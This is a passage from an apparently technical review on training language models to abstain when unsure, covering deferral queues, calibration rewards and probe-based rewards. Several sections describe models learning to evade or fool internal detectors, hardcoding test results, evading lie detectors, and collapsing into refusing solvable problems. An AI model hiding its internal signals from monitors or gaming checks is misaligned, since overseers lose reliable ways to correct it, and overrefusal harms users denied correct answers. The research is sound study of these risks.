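A raw reading could also mislead reviewers. They may take "step not found" as proof that the answer is wrong, or "spider" in the lens's list as proof that the model reasoned correctly. Turning the reading into a task avoids most of these mistakes, because the reviewer looks for the year instead of judging the model's activations.

To find out whether the reading helps reviewers, a developer would have to compare their accuracy with and without it. Asking them would not settle the matter. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students rated how much an AI had influenced their diagnoses. Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same.

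### Time, queues and records

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to a language model took almost nine minutes per case, so 240 referrals would take about 35 hours. If reviewers only had to look up a birth year, at 30 seconds per referral, all 240 would take two hours. The monitor should therefore send people steps they can check in the time available. A reviewer with one minute can't redo a long calculation and is likely to approve the answer instead. If nobody responds in time, the system should abstain or show a warning, because releasing the original answer would have the same effect as approving it.

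Each referral also makes later ones wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a queue of experts who are always right. If an error costs $c_e$ and the queue has length $b$, the system should refer an answer when its probability of being right is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

Here $M(b)$ is the total loss from one more referral, including the delay it causes to others. As the queue grows, $M(b)$ rises and the threshold falls, so the system refers only its more doubtful answers. In the running example, a team that can handle 200 of the 240 daily referrals would fall behind by 40 a day. $M(b)$ would eventually exceed 0.5, and from then on the system should abstain on any further answers with a missing step.

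Saketos and colleagues tested policies for handing off questions in simulations with real model answers. On medical questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its repeated answers agreed. Policies that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best policy that learned from the experts' corrections.

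A system receives corrections only on the questions it refers. If it classes a kind of answer as reliable too early, it stops referring such answers and never gets the corrections that would reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming low accuracy until enough corrections have arrived. A missing-step monitor likewise gets no corrections on answers in which it finds the step, so it should also refer a small random sample of those.

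For each referral, the system should record:

- the question, the model's answer and its output confidence;
- the missing step, its best rank in the readout, and the versions of the model and the lens;
- the reviewer's answer before and after seeing the model's, and the time taken;
- the correct answer, if someone later establishes it independently.

The reviewer's first answer is especially useful because it gives an estimate of $h$ that the model's answer hasn't influenced. The last item matters because reviewers make mistakes too. If the developer counted reviewers' final answers as correct, a wrong answer that a reviewer had approved would be recorded as a success, and the monitor would learn to accept similar answers.

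## Training a model to know when to abstain

Most of the systems described so far leave the model unchanged and use an external monitor or threshold to decide when to abstain. A developer can also train the model itself to decline, by grading its answers and rewarding good outcomes. This training doesn't use the activations, so it can't directly reward the model for noticing a missing step, only for giving fewer wrong answers. Whether the model also declines when a step is missing depends on which clues it learns to rely on.

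### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that confident errors persist largely because of how models are graded. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

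Some errors start earlier, when the model first learns from raw text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say it doesn't know, unless the grading still rewards guessing.

Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scoring answers only on whether they are right. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 15% of the factual questions in the CRAG collection when it had to answer from memory, and afterwards it declined none. Wrong answers rose by 13 percentage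 points and right answers by less than 3.

Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence target $t$ with each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores 0. By the rule derived earlier, with $c = t/(1-t)$, answering then pays only if the answer's chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3.)

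They meant this as a reform of tests. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. Telling an existing model about a penalty doesn't make it change its answers accordingly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that their models kept answering almost everything. Other researchers have therefore built the penalty into the reward used in training.

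### Teaching "I don't know" by example

R-Tuning, an older method from 2024, needs no rewards. It trains a model to imitate examples in which the answer to questions it can't answer is "I don't know". In the version that Wei and colleagues built for comparison, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, they replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". A question that the model gets right only once therefore still counts as known.

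The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, again from memory. The last row is Wei and colleagues' own method.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 45% | 15% | 53% |
| Reward for right answers only | 43% | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| R-Tuning | 26% | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 39% | 16% | 45% | 30% |

R-Tuning reduced the number of errors only because the model answered less often, and the answers it still gave were wrong more often than before. On a Qwen model of similar size, the error rate among the answers given stayed at about 60%, so R-Tuning did little better than withholding answers at random. It did help Llama somewhat when the model could consult retrieved documents.

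### Three outcomes, three rewards

TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a fixed confidence target of 50%. Its training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with a group of responses to the same question. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a reward for right answers only gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With TruthRL's three rewards, "I don't know" scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If a group has more right answers than wrong ones, the average is above 0 and "I don't know" becomes less likely.

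This cut Llama's errors on CRAG by almost two-thirds and lowered its share of right answers by just over one percentage point. With retrieved documents, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Part of this gain comes from better answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with a filter on the original model, before TruthRL training. The filter withheld answers when repeated attempts differed in meaning, and was set to answer as many questions as TruthRL did. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those the filter declined. The two were about equally good at choosing what to withhold, and TruthRL did better overall because its training had also made the model better at answering.

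Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe on the finished model to decide when to abstain. At equal coverage, this combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own signs of confidence, particularly in Llama. The probe held up much better because the researchers refitted it after training.

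### One model for every target

A fixed reward suits only one level of risk. A developer who wants a model to abstain more readily on drug doses than on pub quizzes would have to train two models, unless a single model could learn to follow whatever risk target the prompt states.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Kalai and colleagues' prompt and penalty, choosing a new target at random for each question. The model declined to answer about as often whatever the target was, and it declined too often even at a target of 0, where it should always answer.

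He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a cause in the training algorithm. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions, and abstentions score 0. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, so the average is −4.5 and the spread is 4.5. In both cases, the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1, because the division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Most groups contain only one or two different scores, so the model rarely gets a training signal that reflects the target.

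He and colleagues dropped the division. Penalties at high targets then became so large that they could dominate training, so the researchers multiplied all the scores for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the penalties at high targets without changing when answering has a higher expected score than declining. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model now responds to the target, but 81% is still well short of the 90% the user asked for.

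Dropping the division isn't enough by itself. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also trained without it, but raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by only about two percentage points. They kept $b$ at 1 throughout, which He and colleagues found makes the targets harder to learn, and trained on only 504 questions, compared with 30,000.

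### Rewarding honest confidence

The model can instead state its confidence and leave the decision to a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons in writing, answers, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

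$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. If the model claims 95%, the Brier score costs it on average

$$0.75 \times 0.05^2 + 0.25 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.23$$

If an answer has a 75% chance of being correct and the model's stated confidence is also 75%, the average penalty is $0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75^2 \approx 0.19$. In general, the average penalty is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is lowest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance $p$.

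A model could also avoid the Brier penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but the first term makes this a poor strategy. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $p$, it scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, while the wrong answer scores 0. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report its actual probability. Some other penalties don't guarantee this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, scores $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

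This reward can be derived from the confidence target. Wu and colleagues rescaled Kalai and colleagues' scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, which leaves the decision rule unchanged. Suppose a model that claims confidence $q$ answers at every target below $q$ and abstains at every target above it. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, which is Damani and colleagues' reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that all rewards that resist gaming, in a weak sense it defines, contain a term derived from the same framework.

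Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, which need two facts. They supplied paragraphs with each question, but for two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the needed facts. The model therefore had to handle facts missing from the prompt rather than from its activations.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other question sets |
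|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. Later work varies the training method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Side effects

The most obvious risk is that the model will refuse questions it could answer. After Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions with R-Tuning, it declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83% without the training. A model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

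Heavy penalties for errors, like bad examples, can teach a model to decline problems it could solve. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. When it answered, it was right 70% of the time. With a penalty of about 9.4 per error, it learned to decline at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training. With a penalty of 0.6, it declined 1–3%. Under the heavy penalty, answering scores better than declining only when accuracy is above 90%, and the model's accuracy never exceeded 80% before it stopped answering.

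*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of how training collapses into constant abstention. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, so the model can't learn from them. The training term that normally pulls a model back towards its original behaviour can also fail. A developer should therefore start with a penalty for wrong answers that is low enough for the model's current accuracy.

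Stated confidence can also become uninformative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward like RLCR's. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned the training only lightly, so this result doesn't refute the method. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason. The model learns only from the confidence values it produces, so if it nearly always writes 90% or more, it rarely learns that 60% would have earned a better score.

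Training often transfers poorly to new subjects. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as high on other question sets as on HotpotQA, though still about half that of the untrained model. Terven and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in four ways on trivia questions, and trained a separate selector to decide which of the original model's answers to show. On new trivia questions, the selector beat an ordinary confidence filter, with 14.5% of its displayed answers wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. The benefits of the four training methods varied from run to run. On a second set of factual questions, 43% of the answers the selector displayed were wrong, and at the targets they tested, no method scored better than declining every question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites work in which abstention learned from examples also transferred poorly to other subjects,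 and further training eroded it.

Training a model to reason can unintentionally make it less cautious. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reasoning training raised the calibration error on other subjects from 0.40 to 0.46. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, note that models trained to reason abstain less well than others, citing AbstentionBench among other work. This follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument, since most reasoning training rewards only right answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. It is hard to tell how far the large laboratories have fixed this problem in their products, since the reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no calibration figures.

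### What outcomes alone can't teach

Even if this training makes the model's confidence match its accuracy, the model may still not respond to a missing step, because it can become calibrated in an easier way.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, half have a hidden country and half have a hidden year. The model gets 95% of the country questions and 55% of the year questions right. If it learns to report 95% confidence on the first kind and 55% on the second, it is perfectly calibrated, though it only has to recognise the kind of question. Now suppose the step is missing for 50 of the 500 country questions, and only 30 of those 50 answers are right. The model reports 95% confidence in all 50, although their accuracy is 60%. They contain 20 of the 25 errors on country questions, and with any target between 60% and 95%, the model gives these answers when it should abstain.

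A model earns slightly more reward if it notices the missing steps. If it claims 75% on every question, its total Brier penalty over the 1,000 questions is 187.5. Learning to tell the two kinds of question apart reduces this by 40. Learning to recognise the 50 country questions with a missing step is harder and reduces it by only a further 7. This further reduction gets smaller as missing steps become rarer.

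RLCR's results show that training can improve a model's calibration much more than its ability to pick out errors. On HotpotQA, the training cut the calibration error of the model's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.03, but raised its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, only from 0.54 to 0.69. The answer probabilities of the model trained only for right answers had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72, although their calibration error was 0.36. Wu and colleagues' small model, trained on mathematics to state its confidence, was about as well calibrated on obscure factual questions as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. A model can achieve that partly by learning that it is usually wrong about obscure facts.

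Wei and colleagues believe that TruthRL teaches models to recognise the limits of their knowledge. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, their model declined 84.5%, while some other methods answered nearly all of them wrongly. On MuSiQue, a collection of questions that need several steps, Llama got about 10% right from memory before the training and declined about three-quarters afterwards. Declining so many is sensible, but hard questions often look hard, and the model could do this by spotting long chains of clues, without detecting whether it had found the linking fact.

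Some evidence suggests that models also respond to individual questions. At a penalty of about 2.9, Bottman and Oblomkov's model declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training, and 1% of the rest. But it still answered most of the problems on which its earlier success rate was too low to justify answering at that penalty. In their simplified account of training, what the model learns on one question also changes its behaviour on the others, which would explain why a heavy penalty made it decline even the problems it always solved.

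*TIAR* (2026) ties the credit for abstaining more closely to the question. If the model gets a share $\hat{p}$ of its attempts right, abstaining earns $1-2\hat{p}$, which is 0.5 when the model is right a quarter of the time and −0.8 when it is right nine times in ten. Putting this into TruthRL's reward hardly improved abstention and slightly lowered accuracy, because it also changed the credit for right and wrong answers. *TIAR* therefore adjusts the credit for abstaining separately. The reward still depends on the question's average success rate, so abstaining gets the same credit in every attempt, even though the model may retrieve the linking fact in one and take a shortcut in the next.

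Outcome training is still worth doing, since it can remove many errors unrelated to missing steps. A monitor can also remain useful after this training. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, on logic puzzles, a badly chosen reward taught a model to give the same unproven verdict almost every time, but a probe they had fitted before the training could still read the right verdict from the model's activations. A developer who wants abstention to depend on the missing step itself can keep such a monitor outside the model, or include its reading in the reward and risk teaching the model to hide that the step is missing.

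## Using the internal signal in training without teaching the model to hide it

The simplest way to put a monitor's reading into the reward is to subtract points whenever the monitor raises an alarm:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - \lambda D$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual score of 1 for a right answer, $-c$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. $D$ is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. A model can avoid the penalty by working out the step or by abstaining, and the developer would welcome either. It can also avoid the penalty by changing what the detector sees, which leaves the answer as unreliable as before. Detectors have lost their value under this kind of training, a problem that Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges in simple versions of the method. (Goodfire is a company that develops tools for reading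 and shaping the inside of neural networks.)

To hide a missing step from the detector, a model would presumably produce an intermediate step that plays no part in the answer. For example, "spider" would appear in the lens's list, but "8" would still come from a memorised link. This is an inference, not an experimental result. The nearest evidence comes from Balesni and colleagues, who tried rewarding a readable step. This made the linking name readable on the training questions but didn't improve accuracy.

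### What a penalty for alarms encourages

In the running example, answers with the step missing are right 75% of the time and answers with the step present about 95% of the time. The table gives the average score for each of the model's options when 2 points are deducted for an error and 0.5 for an alarm.

| What the model does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the step missing | 0.25 | −0.25 |
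| Works out the step, then answers | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Answers as before, but the detector no longer fires | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Working out the missing step scores highest, but the model may be unable to do it because it doesn't know a necessary fact, or because it knows both facts but fails to combine them. Of the other options, changing the internal signal's reading scores higher than abstaining.

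If an error loses 4 points, an answer with the step missing scores −0.25 on average even without the penalty. Abstaining scores 0, so it beats changing the reading to avoid the penalty, but the model should then abstain even if there is no penalty. More generally, let $u$ be the average score of the unreliable answer before a penalty of $\lambda$. The penalty makes abstaining better than answering only if $0 < u < \lambda$, and in that range an answer with a changed reading avoids the penalty and scores $u$, which is more than abstaining. So if a model accurately estimates its chance of being right, the penalty changes the decision to abstain only in cases where hiding the missing step would score higher.

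Real models' estimates of their odds of being right aren't that accurate, and a detector could identify particular at-risk answers that training on outcomes alone would miss. This is the main reason to use the detector's reading in training.

False alarms make the penalty worse because it would fall mostly on right answers. In the running example, 180 of the 240 answers with a missing step are right, so three-quarters of the penalties would be for right answers. If the model has memorised the fact, it has no error to fix and can avoid the penalty only by adding a step it doesn't need, withholding a right answer or changing the internal signal's reading.

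### Four ways to use the reading

A developer can use the internal signal in training without penalising the model for raising an alarm. The designs in this table differ in what they reward and in how much the model can gain by changing its activations.

| Design | What the training rewards | Where pressure on the reading arises |
|---|---|---|
| Label once | Text that matches fixed examples | Nowhere at first, but repeated relabelling brings it back |
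| Reward honest reports | A report that matches the reading, whether the step is found or missing | The model gains if the reading becomes easier to predict |
| Score with a frozen copy | Text that the original model's activations rate highly | On the wording, since the trained model's own activations don't count |
| Train on outcomes only | Right answers and sensible abstentions | Only through the developer's choice of which models to keep |

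One option is to label the answers once, before training. The developer runs the lens on the original model's answers, writes a suitable reply for each, and trains the model to imitate those replies. In the question about Emma Stone, if the lens doesn't find her birth year, the reply might be "I haven't confirmed the year she was born, so I'll work that out first." Because the labels are fixed, training doesn't reward the model for changing what the lens reads. But the labels describe the original model, and the trained model may have learned to retrieve the year, in which case it would still say that it hadn't. The developer can relabel with the new model and train again, but each round favours activations that the lens didn't flag in the last one, so many rounds start to resemble rewarding the model for getting past the lens.

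The reply the model is trained to give matters as much as the label. Training it to say "I don't know" for all 240 answers with a missing step would teach it to withhold 180 correct answers, much as R-Tuning led a model to decline mathematics problems it could solve. It would be better to train the model to write out the missing step, and to say "I don't know" only when the combined probability is below the threshold.

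**Rewarding honest reports.** The model answers and reports whether it worked out the intermediate step, and the developer compares the report with the lens's reading. The reward must be for a correct report, never for the absence of an alarm. Each correct report should earn one point, whether the step is missing or present. If only correct reports of missing steps earned a point, the model would do better by having more missing steps.

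Even then, training puts some pressure on the model to make the step readable whether or not it used the step. If the lens finds the step in 76% of answers, a model that always reports "worked out" averages 0.76 points per report. It would average a full point if it also made the step readable every time. The developer could prevent this by taking the readings from a copy of the model that training doesn't change, but then the model would be reporting on the copy's activations instead of its own.

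An honest report also mustn't lose the model points elsewhere. Suppose the system withholds every answer for which the model reports a missing step. When the penalty for an error is 2 points, such an answer would earn 0.25 points on average, so the model loses 0.25 points by reporting honestly. The reward for the report has to be larger than that, or the system has to score the answer as if the model hadn't reported the missing step.

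When a developer trains on outcomes only, as described in the previous section, the model never receives a score that depends on the lens reading. The developer uses the lens only after training, to test the model or run a monitor. The developer can still apply weak pressure by selecting among models, for example by training twenty and releasing the one with the fewest alarms.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, compared training on outcomes with using a probe as the reward. They trained a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every solution exactly. After 100 steps of training on that check alone, the AUROC of a correctness probe rose from 0.91 to 0.98. A probe fitted before training also still worked well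 on the trained model.

The probe worked well as a monitor but reduced accuracy when used as a reward. As a monitor choosing among 16 attempts at each puzzle, it could select answers for about half of the puzzles, with 98% of them correct. When it replaced the exact check as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points if training continued from the outcome-trained model and by 22 points if training began from an earlier version.

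They also tried multiplying the two signals, so that the probe could raise the score of a right solution but could hardly help a wrong one. This prevented the collapse, though the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. For missing steps, multiplying would stop a model from earning points for a wrong answer with a convincing probe reading, but the model could still take a shortcut to a right answer and make an unused step readable.

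These results come from one tiny model on one puzzle, and Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't test the probe as a reward on their larger model. The experiment supports keeping the probe out of the reward, but it doesn't show that every reward based on activations will fail.

### Features as Rewards

The best evidence for a reward of this kind comes from Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own factual errors. The signal indicated factual error in general, not a missing step.

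The study used four probes, all fitted to the original model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, supplied the labels, using web search to check facts.

- One probe finds the pieces of text that make a checkable claim, such as a name or a number.
- Another estimates whether the claim is false. Its AUROC was 0.94.
- The other two grade the model's response to a flagged claim, one for corrections and one for retractions. Each had an AUROC of 0.88.

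When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks the model to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. In one example the researchers chose, the model had written that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, and corrected the number to seven. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because the model only has to identify the doubtful claim and express its uncertainty.

The reward is the grading probe's score multiplied by two scores for whether the response is readable and on topic. The original Gemma gives those two scores in words. To stop the model from relying on retractions, the researchers also adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

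During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma read each response from the model being trained, and the grading probes read the copy's activations, not the trained model's. The trained model could therefore change its score only by changing what it wrote. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, explains that the frozen copy was used so that the model would learn to produce words that score well rather than activations that mislead the probe.

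A second safeguard, which may matter as much, was to keep the probes that flagged claims out of the reward. The model earned points for dealing properly with a flagged claim but not for avoiding a flag, which is close to rewarding an honest report.

After 360 training steps, the system made 58% fewer factual errors on new questions. Most of that reduction depends on the probes running alongside the model while it writes:

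| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections deal with the flagged errors themselves | 13 |

The 58% reduction in errors also requires the system to generate 32 responses to each flagged claim and use the probes to choose one, though the reduction is only slightly smaller without this step. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model made about 31% fewer errors, so somewhat more than half of the improvement needed no training. On its own, the trained model makes only 10% fewer errors.

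That 10% doesn't seem to come from excessive caution. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a drop of two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

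### Whether the probes survived

Prasad and colleagues expected the alarm probes to keep working, because the training reward did not depend on their output. They were less sure about the grading probes. As a test, they had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the grading probes to choose the best, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's own. The chosen responses fixed or retracted essentially the same share of errors in both cases.

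This is good evidence that the reward probes still ranked responses usefully after the training. Gemini, rather than the probes, judged the results. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so an error it consistently misses would go unnoticed at both stages. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand. The comparison also comes from a single training run, and they say further optimisation could change the outcome.

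The alarm probes also worked on the trained model's activations. With corrections inserted into the text, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of the false claims. Without inserted corrections, the figures were 88% and 61%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy failed when they used a probe on the activations of the model in training as a reward, while Prasad and colleagues succeeded with probes on a frozen copy. These results can't show which safeguard made the difference, because Prasad and colleagues also used a model 24 times as large, a different task, extra scores for text quality, and alarms that were not part of the reward. Testing the effect of the frozen copy would require keeping everything else the same.

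A frozen copy would also help much less with missing steps than with factual claims. One model can recognise a false claim in another's writing, as Obeso and colleagues found with their probes, but a missing step is missing inside the model that produced the answer. When the frozen copy reads "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", its activations up to the answer are the same whatever the trained model goes on to write. The lens would therefore give the same result for every attempt, so in practice the design would amount to labelling each question once. The trained model couldn't influence that label, but the label also wouldn't show whether the trained model had retrieved "spider".

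If the model writes out its steps before answering, a probe on the frozen copy could check whether a step such as "She was born in 1988" looks right, just as Goodfire's probes check a claim about Babe Ruth. That would reward sound written steps, which is useful, but it wouldn't reveal whether the steps are missing when the model answers without writing them out.

### The dispute over training on internals

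Goodfire set out its wider plans in February 2026, and critics responded quickly. The opening post of *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the company's essay, objects that optimising a model against a tool for reading it eventually makes the tool worse. One participant adds that a better choice of training signal wouldn't help unless researchers understood every part of the model, because the optimisation pressure would move to the parts they don't understand.

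A more specific version of the objection is that developers need a way of testing the finished model that training hasn't influenced. If the model's behaviour looks bad, they can check its written reasoning, and if that looks fine, they can check its activations. Once they have also trained on the activations, a clean reading could mean either that the model has improved or that the reading no longer works, and they have nothing further to check it against.

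Goodfire accepts that this tension is real and proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release happens once and can use slow and thorough methods. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how models store information, so one form of change could defeat several of them. The J-lens and the R-lens, for example, differ only in how they trace effects through the network, so neither would be much of a check on the other. Swapping "spider" for "ant" and watching the answer would be a more independent test, because it measures whether the model uses the step.

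Neel Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) defends this research but does not endorse using the methods in the most advanced models. Nanda argues that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown why this should be acceptable for a model's output but forbidden for its activations. Some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model did something for the right reason. He also doubts that the tools are good enough yet to justify protecting their use in testing above all else, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust.

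His most useful point for missing steps is that training tends to take the easiest route, so a reading only has to be harder to change than the desired behaviour is to learn. In Goodfire's experiment, writing a better correction was apparently easier than defeating the probes. We can't assume the same for a penalty on missing steps, because models often fail to combine two facts they know, so the desired behaviour is hard. Saying "I haven't worked out the year" is much easier, which is a reason to reward reports instead of readable steps.

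Nanda worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training than about those that use a fixed probe, because refitting pushes the model towards activations that no probe can read. He thinks researchers could probably fit a new probe after training against a fixed one, though he considers this an open question.

One critic replies to Nanda that companies will adopt any method that seems to work unless somebody has already shown that it hides problems, and that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that researchers outside the companies could easily test for this, and he considers it a high priority. He and his critics disagree more about who should have to provide the evidence, and how soon, than about the facts.

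Neither side proposes using these methods on the strongest models yet, and Goodfire's essay says they would need extensive testing first. In the introduction to the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop*, the host reports that two of Goodfire's leaders consider the methods immature and probably unsuitable for such models today. For a developer who wants a model to notice missing steps, the critics' objection is strong enough to rule out using the only available lens in the reward, but not using it to label examples, as long as a different test remains.

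### Conditions under which training stayed honest

In two studies of deception, a detector helped in training under certain conditions. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, models did coding tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into the program. Training could produce honest models if it penalised detected deception heavily enough and a second penalty kept the model close enough to its original version.

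The second penalty is common in reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the original's, $\pi_0$:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{reply})}{\pi_0(\text{reply})}\right]$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports GRPO results for two settings of a lie detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest replies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. When it caught about 90% and wrongly flagged 1%, $\beta$ made much less difference. With DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, changing $\beta$ had no significant effect.

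A missing-step monitor would struggle to meet these conditions. The lie detector wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest replies, while the monitor in the running example flags 20% of right answers. The KL penalty also depends only on the words the model writes, so a model that still writes "8" counts as close to the original even if it no longer uses "spider" to get there.

Staying close to the original also conflicts with learning to abstain, and the conflict is worst for confident answers. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of each reply by $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the original model answers "United States" 99.9% of the time and says "I don't know" 0.1% of the time. An error costs 4 points, so abstaining is worth 0.25 points more than answering. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of abstaining rise from about 1 in 1,000 to

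$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times e^{0.25/0.05} \approx 0.15$$

and the model abstains only 13% of the time, even after perfect training. If the original had abstained 20% of the time, the same reward would raise this to 97%.

One way around the problem is to combine two of the designs. The developer first trains the model on labelled examples, so that it sometimes says "I haven't confirmed the year", then starts outcome training from this version. The KL penalty keeps the model close to a version that already expresses doubt. Whether this would work for missing steps is an open question, because the first stage would have to teach the model to express doubt about the answers that are missing a step.

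### Counterfactual reflection training

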